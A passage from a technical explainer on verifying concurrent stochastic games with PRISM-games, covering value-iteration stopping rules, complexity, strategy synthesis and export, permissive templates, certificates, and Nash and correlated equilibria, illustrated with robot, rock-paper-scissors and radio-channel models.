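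Grobelna and colleagues solve the problem by analysing which randomised choices leave an end component whatever the opponent does. After each update, their algorithm lowers any upper bound that depends only on staying inside the component. They prove that the lower and upper bounds then converge to the value, which provides the first correct stopping rule for value iteration on concurrent reachability games.

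Two earlier attempts had failed. One could return an "upper bound" below the true value, and its mistake could not be repaired. The other, *Stopping Criteria for Value and Strategy Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability Games* (2019), considered which actions leave an end component but not which randomised strategies do, and its bounds may never meet.

PRISM can compute two-sided bounds for Markov chains and MDPs with the option `-intervaliter`. For concurrent games, Kwiatkowska and colleagues described such bounds as a possible extension in 2020, and Grobelna and colleagues left an implementation in PRISM-games to future work. The current version of PRISM-games listed on PRISM's website, 3.2.1 from January 2024, predates the new stopping rule.

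A user can still get bounds for a particular game by fixing strategies. If player 1's strategy is fixed, player 2 faces an MDP, and a sound MDP method gives a lower bound, which is a probability that player 1 can ensure. Fixing player 2's strategy gives an upper bound in the same way. In hide-or-run, running with probability 1/1001 gives a lower bound of about 0.999, while no fixed throwing probability for player 2 gives an upper bound below 1. These bounds leave an uncertainty of about 0.001 in the reported answer.

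### Rounding and exact arithmetic

Computers usually store numbers with about 16 significant digits, so rounding adds some error. Near the end of the computation for hide-or-run, each update changes the estimate by roughly the square of the remaining error. Once the error is around 10⁻⁸, the change is around 10⁻¹⁶, which is too small to alter the stored estimate, so a stricter tolerance can't improve it. For properties with a deadline, rounding is the only source of error. Rounding can also make upper and lower bounds incorrect unless the program rounds upper bounds up and lower bounds down.

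Exact arithmetic with fractions avoids this, and PRISM's `-exact` option provides it for Markov chains and MDPs. In these models and in turn-based games, the reachability probabilities are fractions if the model's probabilities are fractions.

In concurrent games the value may be irrational. Suppose that whenever player 1 hides and player 2 waits, there is a one-half chance that player 1 freezes and loses. The top-left entry of the matrix becomes *v*/2, and the value satisfies

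*v* = 1/(2 − *v*/2), so *v* = 2 − √2 ≈ 0.586.

This number is irrational, so an exact method must either describe it by an equation or only decide yes-or-no questions, such as whether it is at least 0.58. Value iteration approximates it quickly, because each step near the answer removes more than four-fifths of the error.

### How hard the problem is

The difficulty depends on the type of model. The table shows what is known about deciding whether the value reaches a given threshold.

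| Model | Known complexity |
|---|---|
| MDP | polynomial time |
| Turn-based game | in NP ∩ coNP, with no polynomial-time algorithm known |
| Concurrent game | in PSPACE, and at least as hard as comparing sums of square roots |

A problem in NP ∩ coNP has a short proof for either answer. In a turn-based game, the proof can be one side's best strategy, which names a single action for each of its states. Fixing that strategy leaves an MDP, which can be solved in polynomial time to check the proof. Finding the strategy may be harder. *A Direct Reduction from Stochastic Parity Games to Simple Stochastic Games* (2025) recalls that reachability is equivalent, up to polynomial time, to a much broader class of turn-based goals that includes conditions on what happens infinitely often. A polynomial-time algorithm for reachability would therefore yield one for those goals as well.

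No polynomial-time algorithm is known even for turn-based games without random transitions in which the players compete over a long-run average or a discounted total, according to *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (2026). The paper's main result is that after small random changes to the numbers in a game, a variant of strategy iteration, which repeatedly improves a complete strategy, takes polynomial time on average. This helps to explain why these games are usually easy in practice.

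For concurrent games, the PSPACE method encodes the game as a system of polynomial equations and inequalities, and solvers for such systems are too slow to be practical. The lower bound, cited by Brice and colleagues, comes from the problem of deciding whether a sum of square roots of whole numbers is below a given whole number. Nobody knows whether that problem is in NP. Deciding almost-sure winning takes only polynomial time, which is why the precomputation is fast in theory.

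### Hills in a row

Value iteration on a concurrent game can take a number of steps doubly exponential in the number of states. A longer version of hide-or-run shows how this happens. Suppose player 1 has to pass three hills in a row, and player 2 has a new snowball at each one. If player 1 hides while player 2 waits, player 1 goes back to the first hill. Player 1 still loses by running into a snowball.

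Suppose player 1 runs with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ at the three hills, and the chance of losing must stay below about ε.

- If player 2 throws only at the third hill, player 1 loses with probability *p*₃, so *p*₃ can be at most about ε.
- If player 2 throws only at the second, each visit there risks a loss with probability *p*₂ for a chance of about *p*₃ of getting home. So *p*₂ can be at most about ε*p*₃, or ε².
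- If player 2 throws only at the first, the risk is *p*₁ and the chance of getting home is about *p*₂*p*₃. So *p*₁ can be at most about ε*p*₂*p*₃, or ε⁴.

Each additional hill squares the smallest probability. With ten hills the game has only 12 states, but for ε = 0.01 player 1 has to run at the first hill with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰²⁴. The smallest positive number in standard double-precision arithmetic is about 5 × 10⁻³²⁴, so a computer would store this probability as 0. Player 1 would then never run at the first hill, and the opponent could keep player 1 there forever.

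Such caution also makes the game longer. With three hills and ε = 0.01, player 2 can make it last about 10¹⁴ rounds on average by always waiting. After *n* steps, value iteration has computed only what player 1 can ensure within *n* rounds, so it needs many steps when the game is long.

Grobelna and colleagues cite doubly exponential upper and lower bounds on the number of steps, the lower one coming from a game whose states all have value 1. Their method has the same worst case, because in that game the upper bound on the values is already correct and doesn't make the lower bound converge any faster. They also mention a newer algorithm whose running time is only singly exponential in the number of states, but nobody had compared the two in practice. Worst-case bounds are a poor guide to speed here, since value iteration is usually faster than linear programming on MDPs even though only linear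 programming has a polynomial guarantee.

### Model sizes and running times

The most detailed timings for concurrent games are from 2020, when Kwiatkowska and colleagues tested version 3.0 of PRISM-games on a 2.1 GHz processor, with 16 GB of memory for the program. The tool stored the games explicitly, state by state, rather than as decision diagrams. Results for some of the larger models are below, with one small model for comparison. Where two iteration counts are given, the query was about an expected reward and needed two runs.

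| Model | States | Transitions | Iterations | Graph analysis | Value iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two robots on a 24 × 24 grid | 330,626 | 23,049,650 | 34 + 33 | 57 s | 745 s |
| Investors, 48 months | 1,972,773 | 10,435,876 | 98 + 97 | 395 s | 2,770 s |
| User and service providers | 714,849 | 3,465,558 | 29 + 1 | 43 s | 6,762 s |
| ALOHA, expected time | 3,334,681 | 17,834,254 | 362 + 279 | 315 s | 3,836 s |
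| ALOHA with a deadline | 2,237,981 | 9,561,201 | 23 | 36 s | 9 s |
| Intrusion detection, 200 rounds | 600 | 3,983 | 201 + 201 | 0.5 s | 7 s |

The number of states alone is a poor predictor of running time. The model with service providers has about a fifth as many states as the largest ALOHA model and needed far fewer iterations, but it took longer. It processed about 3,000 state updates per second (states times iterations, divided by time), compared with over 500,000 for ALOHA. In ALOHA, each side has only one action in almost every state, so almost all of the linear programs are trivial. In the service provider model, one side has up to 16 actions in a state and the other up to 8.

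Kwiatkowska and colleagues conclude that if players have real choices in almost every state, the largest games that can be solved within two hours have a few hundred thousand states. The pursuit games that Brice and colleagues tested in 2026 were far smaller, with under 2,000 states.

Accuracy also depends on whether play in the model ends after a fixed time. It does in the investor model, which needed two iterations per month plus two more in its first run, and in the intrusion model, which needed one per round plus one. The estimates for these models stop changing altogether once the iteration has covered that time, so the answers are as exact as those for a property with a deadline. Play in the ALOHA model without a deadline has no fixed end, so after 362 iterations we know only that the changes in the estimates had become small.

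## Strategy synthesis and reading a strategy graph

Building a controller requires a strategy as well as a value. PRISM-games can construct the strategy and export it as a graph of every situation that can arise while the coalition follows it. Constructing the strategy takes care, because an action can preserve a state's value without ever bringing the player closer to the target.

### From values to actions

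The simplest method is to choose the action in each state whose next states have the best average value. Kwiatkowska and Parker, in *Automated Verification and Strategy Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems*, apply it to the robot on six squares. From the start, going east moves the robot one square with probability 0.6 and otherwise leaves it where it is. Its best chance of reaching the first goal is 0.5 from either square, so going east gives 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5. Going south leads to a dead end with probability 0.8 and gives only 0.15, so the robot should go east.

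If there is a deadline, the tool stores the best action at each step of the backward induction. In a concurrent game, the linear program for each state already gives the probability of choosing each action.

### The waiting trap

Suppose the two-route robot gets a third action, which leaves it at the start:

```
[wait] s=0 -> true;
```

The robot's best chance of reaching the goal is still 1. The long route leads either to the goal or back to the start, and both have value 1, so its average is 1. Waiting leads back to the start, so its average is also 1. The simple method therefore allows either action. But the start has value 1 only because the robot can take the long route later, and a robot that always waits never reaches the goal.

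The trap affects only players who want to reach a target. A player who wants to avoid the target loses nothing by waiting forever, so Kwiatkowska and Parker's simple rule works for minimum probabilities.

Abate, in *Strategy synthesis for MDPs*, adds a second requirement for maximum probabilities: the chosen actions must also guarantee reachability, which a tool can check on the graph of the model. One way is to work backwards from the target:

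1. Start with a set that contains only the target states.
2. Look for a state outside the set with a value-preserving action that has some chance of leading into the set. Record that action and add the state.
3. Repeat until there are no more states to add.

For the robot, this records the long route, because waiting leads only to the start, which is not yet in the set. From every state in the final set, the recorded actions give some chance of reaching the target within a fixed number of steps, so the probability that the robot circles forever is 0. In a turn-based game, an opponent's state is added to the set only if every value-preserving action of the opponent has some chance of leading into the set.

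A tool that uses value iteration can instead replace its recorded action only when another action strictly improves the estimate. If the estimates start at 0, the first update records the short route (0.8) and the second records the long route (0.9). Waiting only returns the previous estimate, so the tool never records waiting. The graph analysis needs a similar change because it identifies the states with value 1 before value iteration begins.

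Neither method can produce an optimal strategy for hide-or-run, because none exists. With the exact value of 1 in the matrix, the linear program's only solution is to always hide, and player 2 can then wait forever. The approximate values give a better strategy. In the last update before the usual stopping rule applies, the solution is to run with probability 1/1001, which guarantees exactly the probability the tool would report.

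### Exporting a strategy

In PRISM, one option both computes the value and writes the strategy to a file:

```
prism robot.prism -pf 'Pmax=? [ F "goal" ]' -exportstrat strat.dot
```

PRISM's *Strategies* describes three kinds of output. An action list has one line per state, such as `(0):long`. An induced model is what remains of the model once the strategy has fixed its choices, and PRISM can reload it for further analysis. A dot file contains the induced model in a plain-text graph format that programs such as Graphviz can draw.

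By default, PRISM removes the choices that the strategy has settled, so an MDP becomes a Markov chain. With `mode=restrict`, it keeps the original model type but leaves only the chosen action in each state. Strategies with memory are easiest to follow as a graph, which also shows how the memory changes. In the graph for "long first, then short", the start state appears twice, once for each attempt. The state numbers in the graph file refer to this enlarged model, not the original.

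The graphical interface can also step through a strategy. PRISM-games' *Instructions* explain that the simulator lists the available choices, with a column showing what the strategy would do. An entry of `1->1.0` means that the strategy takes choice 1 with probability 1. The user can pick the opponents' moves by hand and see how the strategy responds.

Qi (2023), in *Empty .dot for smg model*, reported that PRISM-games 3.1 exported empty .dot files for turn-based games, even the supplied examples, although concurrent games worked. Parker replied that the developers had since overhauled the code and fixed the export, but that a few older strategy features were temporarily missing.

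### Reading the rock-paper-scissors graph

PRISM's website has a strategy graph for the query

```
<<player2>> Pmax=? [ win!=1 U win=2 ]
```

which is player 2's best guaranteed chance of winning a round before player 1 does. Each vertex is a state of the game, labelled with its number and the value of `win`, which records the result of the latest round.

The edge labels show both players' choices, separated by `--`. For player 2, they give the probabilities in the strategy that the tool computed, which are 1/3 each for rock, paper and scissors in every state where nobody has won yet. The graph includes every move available to player 1. Once somebody has won, player 2's later moves don't affect the result of the query.

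The graph treats the players differently because the strategy has to work against any opponent. If it showed player 1 playing only rock, it would leave out player 2's response to everything else. It gives no probabilities for player 1's moves because the query makes no assumption about how player 1 behaves. (When the players pursue separate goals, the exported graph has computed choices for both.)

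The strategy graph contains exactly the states that play can reach when player 2 follows the strategy. It leaves out actions that player 2 never takes under the strategy, along with any states that only those actions could reach, but includes all the opponent's actions and every state they can lead to.

The graph for "always long" has no broken state, which proves that the robot in the model can never break while following that strategy. A state's presence proves only that play can reach it, possibly with a tiny probability or only against a very strange opponent.

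After a draw, the rock-paper-scissors game can loop back to the same vertex, but whichever move player 1 makes, the game has a 2/3 chance of leaving it, so somebody eventually wins with probability 1. In the graph for a robot that always waits, the only edge from the start leads back to the start, so the robot never leaves. More generally, if an opponent can keep play away from the target forever by its choice of edges, the strategy does not guarantee reaching the target with probability 1.

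### Fixing the strategy and checking other properties

PRISM-games can also combine the strategy with the game to make a new model, called their product. For a memoryless strategy σ in a two-player concurrent game, the new transition probabilities are

δ′(*s*, *b*)(*s′*) = Σ σ(*s*)(*a*) · δ(*s*, (*a*, *b*))(*s′*), summed over the player's actions *a*.

The opponent still chooses *b*, but the player's own choice has become part of the chance in the model.

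Kwiatkowska and colleagues give an example with three players. The user first synthesises a strategy for player 1 that reaches `goal1` with probability at least 0.5. The product is then a game between players 2 and 3, and the user can check whether they can together reach `goal2` with probability at least 0.99. Player 1 keeps following the `goal1` strategy in this check, whereas the same check on the original game would treat player 1 as an opponent who does everything possible to stop them.

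The same construction also gives the average number of rounds until somebody wins at rock-paper-scissors, while the original query gave only the probability of winning first. When player 2 follows the strategy of playing each move with probability 1/3, this average is 1.5, whatever player 1 does.

### Using the product as a check

If there is one opponent, or all the opponents act together, the product is an MDP. Solving it gives the strategy's worst-case result without relying on the method that produced the strategy.

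Suppose a faulty tool returned a strategy for player 2 that plays rock with probability 1/2 and paper and scissors with probability 1/4 each, and reported a value of 1/2. A user could write the product by hand:

```
mdp

module game
  win : [-1..2];
  // player 1 chooses; player 2's move is now random
  [rock]     win<1 -> 1/2 : (win'=0) + 1/4 : (win'=2) + 1/4 : (win'=1);
  [paper]    win<1 -> 1/2 : (win'=1) + 1/4 : (win'=0) + 1/4 : (win'=2);
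  [scissors] win<1 -> 1/2 : (win'=2) + 1/4 : (win'=1) + 1/4 : (win'=0);
  []         win>0 -> true;
endmodule
```

The query `Pmin=? [ win!=1 U win=2 ]` returns 1/3, so the strategy does not guarantee 1/2. Here is what happens if player 1 makes the same move in every round:

| Player 1 always plays | Player 2 wins the round | Player 2 loses it | Draw | Player 2 wins first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
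| Paper | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Scissors | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2/3 |

Player 1's best reply is always to play paper, which beats player 2's most common move. Mixing moves would not help player 1, since the product is an MDP. Changing all the probabilities in the model to 1/3 gives 1/2 in every row, which confirms the published strategy.

PRISM can run a similar check automatically on MDPs. With the option `-test:strat`, PRISM generates a strategy for each property, checks the property again on the induced model and reports whether the two results match. This would catch a robot stuck in the waiting trap, because the second result would be 0 instead of 1. If the property is a bound that PRISM finds to be false, the strategy should be a counterexample to it. The option does not recheck nested formulas under the strategy.

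Such a check can confirm that a strategy guarantees the reported probability, but it cannot show that no other strategy does better.

### When the graph is too large to read

The first version of PRISM-games could solve a turn-based game with 6,241,312 states. The strategy graph for a game that large is too big for a person to read, even if the strategy avoids most of the states.

A strategy graph can also be large when the strategy is simple. An example on PRISM's site adds a round counter to rock-paper-scissors. With a limit of *k* rounds, the extended model has 3*k* + 4 reachable states, or 34 for ten rounds and 3,004 for a thousand. Player 1 can maximise the expected score by playing each move with probability 1/3 in every state, so the graph for a thousand rounds would repeat the same short rule thousands of times.

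For a large strategy, it is usually better to compute specific properties of the product, such as the highest probability with which the opponents can cause a collision, or the longest they can make the robot's expected arrival time.

Another option is to look for a strategy that is short enough to read. Aruta, Malvone and colleagues (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics*, write strategies as ordered lists of rules, each with a condition and an action. The agent follows the first rule whose condition holds, and the last rule's condition is always true, so there is always a rule to follow. A delivery robot's strategy might be "if the battery is low, go to the charger; otherwise, deliver". A limit on the total length of the conditions keeps the list readable.

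The number of possible lists grows exponentially with this limit, so searching them all soon becomes impractical. Aruta and colleagues instead have a language model propose a strategy, which a model checker then accepts or rejects. With the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, the system reached 92% accuracy on whether it could find a valid strategy. A mistake by the language model cannot make the checker accept a bad strategy, but failing to find a valid strategy does not prove that none exists. The method covers games without random transitions. Its rules cannot randomise, so they could express "always take the long route" but not the optimal strategy for rock-paper-scissors.

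### Templates that leave several choices open

A single strategy may be too rigid for a robot whose planned route is blocked or whose motor is overheating. A permissive strategy allows several actions in a state, and any choice among them keeps the guarantee. *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (Dräger, Forejt and colleagues, 2015) developed this idea for stochastic games between a controller and its environment.

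It is not enough to allow every value-preserving action, since that would include waiting forever. Anand, Baier and colleagues (2026), in *Concurrent Permissive Strategy Templates*, deal with this by combining three kinds of rule:

- The player must never take an unsafe action.
- The player may take a "co-live" action only finitely often.
- The player must keep giving enough probability to certain groups of "live" actions, which make progress towards the target.

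Stated precisely, the third rule requires that if play keeps returning to the states concerned, the probabilities that the player gives to each live group there add up to infinity over time. A constant probability of 0.01 satisfies this, as does the sequence 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The sequence 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on does not, because it adds up to only 1/2. Player 2 used that sequence in hide-or-run to have a good chance of never throwing the snowball.

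In Anand and colleagues' example, a robot has to enter a green area while another robot is outside it. The robots move simultaneously, each either clockwise or anticlockwise. If the first robot's moves are predictable, the other can always block it, so in the states where this matters, the template requires the first robot to choose each direction with positive probability, but it does not fix the exact probabilities. With equal probabilities, the robot generally needed about three steps on average. When the other robot's moves followed a fixed distribution, a robot that adjusted its probabilities to what it observed was noticeably faster and still certain to succeed eventually.

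Templates are also easy to combine. If one covers repeatedly visiting a charger and another covers visiting a loading bay, the robot can follow both sets of rules at once unless they conflict, for example because one template forbids all the actions in a live group of the other. When Anand and colleagues added one randomly chosen goal of this kind to an existing one, at most 36% of attempts led to a conflict. They used four games converted from turn-based benchmarks, so the rate could be quite different for real concurrent systems. Their games have no random transitions, and the templates cover only winning with probability 1.

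### Certificates for probabilities below 1

When the guarantee is a probability such as 75%, safe actions are harder to identify, because taking a risk in one state reduces the risk allowed in others. *Towards Actionable Strategy Certificates in Stochastic Parity Games* (Baier, Cauquil and colleagues, 2026) solves this for turn-based games by attaching to each state a number that limits the probability of failure from there.

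In their example, a robot starts at one of two locations, chosen at random, and has to get to a factory. From either location, a safe path always gets it there, and a risky path leaves it stuck with probability 0.5. The robot must avoid getting stuck with probability at least 0.75. One certificate assigns 0.25 to the start and both locations, 0 to the factory and 1 to being stuck. The robot may then choose as it likes, provided that the number does not rise on average. If it takes the risky path with probability *p*, this requires

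0.25 ≥ 0.5*p*,

so *p* can be anything up to 0.5. In states where the environment chooses, the condition must hold for every action it could take.

These conditions prove the guarantee because the number starts at 0.25, never rises on average and equals 1 if the robot gets stuck, so the probability of getting stuck is at most 0.25. Anyone can check the conditions one state at a time without solving the game. Every memoryless strategy that meets the required probability has a certificate of this kind.

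But one certificate does not cover every acceptable strategy. The robot could also always take the risky path from the first location and never from the second. Its total risk would still be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, but this strategy needs a certificate with 0.5 at the first location and 0 at the second. Baier and colleagues use a linear program to find a certificate that leaves as much freedom as possible in the states the designer chooses.

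The numbers limit only the risk, so a robot could satisfy them without doing any work at the factory. Baier and colleagues therefore add a template, which here requires the robot to keep returning to maintain the machines. For optimal strategies, each state's number is 1 minus its value. To follow the certificate, a strategy must then choose actions that preserve the value, and the template prevents it from waiting forever.

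The method was tested on six case studies with between 257 and 34,645 states. Computing the certificates and templates took between a few seconds and about a minute, excluding the time to find a first strategy. In another experiment, a robot in a hallway measured how much wear each available move would cause and chose among the moves that its certificate allowed. This reduced total wear by 40% compared with the original fixed strategy, while keeping the same guarantee of about 0.86. The wear figures were random numbers, and the fixed strategy could not react to them, so the saving on a real robot could be very different. The guarantee holds for every choice that the certificate and template allow, so it does not depend on the wear figures.

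## Equilibria between agents with different goals

The guarantees so far assume that everyone outside the coalition is an opponent. That assumption fits an attacker, but two delivery robots in the same corridor have no reason to block each other, and if each plans as though the other will, both can end up with worse results. PRISM-games can also look for an equilibrium, in which each side pursues its own goal and neither gains by changing its strategy alone.

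### The stag hunt

Kwiatkowska and colleagues illustrate the idea with a version of the stag hunt, a standard example in game theory. Hunters who work together can catch a stag, but a hunter who tries alone gets nothing. Here player 1 is a single hunter, and two others form a coalition that can send both of its members, one or none. Each cell gives player 1's payoff, then the coalition's:

| | Coalition sends none | Sends one | Sends both |
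|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 stays out** | 2, 4 | 2, 2 | 2, 0 |
| **Player 1 joins** | 0, 4 | 4, 6 | 6, 9 |

Player 1 can guarantee a payoff of 2 by staying out, and the coalition can guarantee 4 by sending nobody. Neither can guarantee more, so worst-case analysis gives 2 and 4, although payoffs of 6 and 9 are available.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. This game has three:

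- Nobody hunts the stag. The values are (2, 4).
- Player 1 joins with probability 4/9, and the coalition sends both hunters with probability 1/3 and otherwise none. The values are again (2, 4).
- Everybody hunts the stag. The values are (6, 9).

In the second equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy. Joining gives player 1 an average of 6 × 1/3 = 2, the same as staying out. The coalition averages 9 × 4/9 = 4 from sending both hunters, 4 from sending none and about 3.8 from sending one.

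To choose between equilibria, PRISM-games looks for a social-welfare equilibrium, which has the largest sum of values. The sums here are 6, 6 and 15, so the tool reports the third. For quantities that players want to keep low, such as time or the risk of a fault, it looks for a social-cost equilibrium, which has the smallest sum among the equilibria where no player can lower its own cost by deviating alone. If the numbers in the table were costs, player 1 would stay out and the coalition would send both hunters, at costs of 2 and 0.

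Games with several steps need a stronger condition, subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the strategies form an equilibrium from every state, including states that play never reaches if everyone follows them. This rules out empty threats. For example, a robot cannot keep another out of a corridor by threatening a collision that it would prefer to avoid if the other entered.

In an approximate equilibrium, or ε-equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by deviating alone. PRISM-games uses ε-equilibria for unbounded properties, which have no deadline, because an exact equilibrium may not exist. Suppose player 2's goal in hide-or-run is to keep player 1 from getting home. There is no exact equilibrium because player 1 has no optimal strategy. But if player 1 runs with probability ε in each round and player 2 throws immediately, player 1 could gain only ε by changing strategy, and player 2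 could gain nothing. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe the existence of exact equilibria for unbounded properties as an open problem, but ε-equilibria exist for every ε above zero. In all their case studies with unbounded properties, the strategies they computed had ε = 0.

### Equilibrium formulas

An equilibrium formula in rPATL separates two coalitions with a colon and adds up their goals:

⟨⟨C:C′⟩⟩max≥x (P[ψ₁] + P[ψ₂])

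A formula with the bound `max>=x` is true if there is a subgame-perfect social-welfare equilibrium in which the probabilities of the two objectives add up to at least *x*. Replacing `max` with `min` specifies a social-cost equilibrium, and replacing `P` with `R` specifies expected rewards instead of probabilities. A query with `max=?` returns the sum itself.

A bound on the sum only loosely constrains each player's probability. A total of 1.6 could mean 0.8 each, or 1 and 0.6. Only a total of 2 determines both probabilities, since neither can exceed 1. Several equilibria may also share the highest sum, and the tool then picks the one best for player 1. Listing the players in a different order can therefore change the values it reports for each player.

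### Two users on one channel

The radio model from PRISM's website has two users with limited energy who share a channel. Here it is without one variable that the query below doesn't need:

```
csg

player p1 mac1 endplayer
player p2 mac2 endplayer

const int emax;     // attempts each user can afford
const int smax;     // messages each user wants to send
const double q1;    // chance of success for a lone transmission
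const double q2;    // chance of success if both transmit

module channel
  c : bool init false;    // true = transmission failed
  [t1,w2] true -> q1 : (c'=false) + (1-q1) : (c'=true);
  [w1,t2] true -> q1 : (c'=false) + (1-q1) : (c'=true);
  [t1,t2] true -> q2 : (c'=false) + (1-q2) : (c'=true);
endmodule

module mac1
  e1    : [0..emax] init emax;
  sent1 : [0..smax+1];
  [w1] true -> true;      // wait
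  [t1] e1>0 -> (sent1'=c'?sent1:min(sent1+1,smax+1)) & (e1'=e1-1);
endmodule

module mac2 = mac1 [ e1=e2, sent1=sent2, w1=w2, t1=t2 ] endmodule
```

In the worked example, each user has energy for two transmissions and wants to send two messages, so a single failure puts the goal out of reach. A transmission succeeds with probability 0.9 if one user transmits and 0.75 if both do. The query is

```
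<<p1:p2>>max=? (P[F sent1=smax] + P[F sent2=smax])
```

In the synthesised strategies, user 1 waits while user 2 transmits. User 2 stops once it has sent both messages or failed once, and user 1 then transmits. Each user reaches its goal with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the two probabilities sum to 1.62.

In the exported strategy graph, edges are labelled `CSG` and list both users' choices until one user reaches its goal. After that, edges are labelled `MDP` and list a single joint choice, because the two users then act as one coalition for the remaining goal. Unlike the rock-paper-scissors graph, this one includes only the computed choices, so it doesn't show what would happen if a user chose differently.

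This equilibrium is easy to check by hand. A user could not do better than 0.81 even with the channel to itself, so neither can gain by deviating. The check is useful because the convergence proof for unbounded goals does not cover this model. The proof assumes that each goal's outcome eventually settles with probability 1 whatever the players do, but these users could both wait forever.

The benefit of cooperating depends on the time available. With a deadline of four slots, taking turns still gives each user 0.81. If user 2 used its energy to cause collisions, backward induction shows that user 1 could guarantee only about 0.68. Without a deadline, user 1 could get as close to 0.81 as it liked despite user 2's interference, by transmitting so rarely and unpredictably that user 2 would probably waste both attempts. In *Equilibria-based Probabilistic Model Checking for Concurrent Stochastic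 Games*, Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues found a related effect in a version where users try to send as many messages as possible. Both users always transmit under a tight time limit, but use separate slots when they have more time.

The equilibrium depends on the users' goals as well as the rules. In a smaller version, each user has energy for one message, and a lone transmission always succeeds. If both users only want their message to get through, they take turns and succeed with probability 1. If each wants to be among the first to send, the only social-welfare equilibrium is for both to transmit immediately, which lowers their probability of success because the transmissions are simultaneous.

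### How the tool finds an equilibrium

The overall method is the same as for worst-case values, with backward induction for deadlines and value iteration otherwise. However, each state gives a bimatrix game, with one payoff matrix for each player. Each entry in a player's matrix is an average of that player's values in the possible next states.

PRISM-games solves bimatrix games using labelled polytopes. Each player's mixture of actions is labelled with the player's own actions that it never uses and the opponent's actions that are best responses to it. The polytopes are the regions of mixtures that share a label. A pair of mixtures is an equilibrium exactly when their labels together include every action of both players, so that each action is either unused or a best response. In the mixed equilibrium of the stag hunt, the coalition never sends one hunter, and all other actions are best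 responses.

The tool passes these conditions to an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic constraints. Each time the solver finds an equilibrium, the tool excludes it and runs the solver again. When no more can be found, the tool picks the equilibrium with the largest sum. This can be slow when a game has many equilibria. One test game with 12 actions per player had 523,251 of them and took the faster solver 6,368 seconds. Another of the same size had 15 and took about 8 seconds.

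Once one side's result can no longer change, the tool solves an MDP in which both sides work toward the other side's goal. This is consistent with equilibrium because the first side cannot gain by acting differently. But it assumes that an agent with nothing at stake will help, and a real robot that has finished its task might stop where it blocks the other.

Picking the best equilibrium in every state does not always give the best equilibrium of the whole game. Suppose two players start with a round in which each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. In a second round, each gets 5 if both choose *a*, 1 if both choose *b*, and nothing otherwise. The tool solves the second round first and picks *a*. The only equilibrium of the first round is then for both to defect, so the two players together get 12 in total over both rounds.

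The players could do better by cooperating in the first round and choosing *b* in the second if anyone defected. A player who defected would then gain 1 in the first round and lose 4 in the second. The threat is credible because it is an equilibrium for both players to choose *b*. Cooperating this way gives a total of 16, so a formula requiring at least 13 should be true, but the tool's method evaluates it as false. Kwiatkowska and colleagues infer from the choice made in each state that their result is optimal, which overlooks such threats. It is safer to read the reported sum as one that some equilibrium achieves, apart from numerical error, than as the highest possible.

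For unbounded properties, value iteration stops when the sum of the values has almost stopped changing. As in the worst-case computation, this stopping rule gives no bound on the error.

### Robots crossing a grid

The robot experiments compare the two kinds of analysis. Two robots start in opposite corners of a square grid, and each has to reach the other's corner without crashing. They move simultaneously, one square at a time, horizontally, vertically or diagonally towards their goals. With probability 0.25, a diagonal move takes the robot in one of the two neighbouring directions instead.

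| Grid | Robot 1's worst case | Each robot at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 0.9116 | 1 |
| 10 × 10 | 0.9392 | 1 |
| 20 × 20 | 0.9581 | 1 |

There is no time limit, so robots that both want to arrive can avoid each other. The difference shrinks on larger grids, where robot 1 has more room to avoid the other robot.

A tight deadline can bring the robots' goals into conflict. On a 3 × 3 grid with a two-step deadline, a robot can arrive in time only by making two successful diagonal moves through the centre. If both robots try this, robot 1 arrives only when robot 2's first move goes astray and both of its own moves succeed, which has probability 0.75 × 0.25 × 0.75 ≈ 0.14. The same is true of robot 2. If robot 1 headed north first, robot 2's probability would rise to about 0.49, and the sum of the two robots' probabilities would rise from 0.28 to 0.52. But robot 1's own probability would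 fall to about 0.02, so it would do better by returning to the diagonal. The strategies with the higher sum are therefore not an equilibrium, and a social-welfare equilibrium maximises the sum only among equilibria.

With a few more steps on grids of odd size, one robot takes the diagonal and the other goes round, so the two identical robots have unequal chances. Kwiatkowska and colleagues explain that if both took the same route, whether the diagonal or the longer way round, either could improve its own chances by switching to the other route.

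The researchers made similar comparisons in several other case studies. They fixed the strategy that one side would use against an opponent, then computed the best and worst results that the other side could produce. At least one side always did better at equilibrium, and in all but one case study neither did worse. However, computing an equilibrium takes longer. On a 16 × 16 grid, finding the equilibrium for the expected number of steps took about 3,280 seconds, compared with about 100 seconds for one robot's worst case.

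### Several coalitions

The first equilibrium formulas allowed only two coalitions. Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues extended them to any number of coalitions in *Multi-player Equilibria Verification for Concurrent Stochastic Games*. The extended formulas list the coalitions as ⟨⟨C₁:…:Cₘ⟩⟩ and give each one a goal.

Adding a third player makes the equations harder to solve, because each player's expected payoff now involves products of the other players' probabilities. The tool goes through every support, which is a choice of the actions each player uses with positive probability. Three players with five actions each have 31³ = 29,791 supports. An SMT solver discards many of the impossible supports, and a nonlinear optimiser handles the rest. On two test games of this size, the optimiser took 337 and 5,801 seconds, and the tool has to solve such a game for every state at every step.

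The shortcut for a side that has finished also no longer works, because that side's moves can still affect the others, and merging it with one of them would give its partner an unfair advantage. The tool therefore keeps the finished side in the game with a fixed payoff.

### Correlated equilibria and fairness

In a correlated equilibrium, a random device draws a combination of actions from a known distribution and sends each player its own action as a signal. No player can gain by ignoring its signal while the others follow theirs. The players follow their signals out of self-interest, whereas members of a coalition follow a shared coin because they have the same goal.

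Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues added this option to PRISM-games in *Correlated Equilibria and Fairness in Concurrent Stochastic Games*. They also added a second way to choose between equilibria, social fairness, which minimises the difference between the highest and lowest values.

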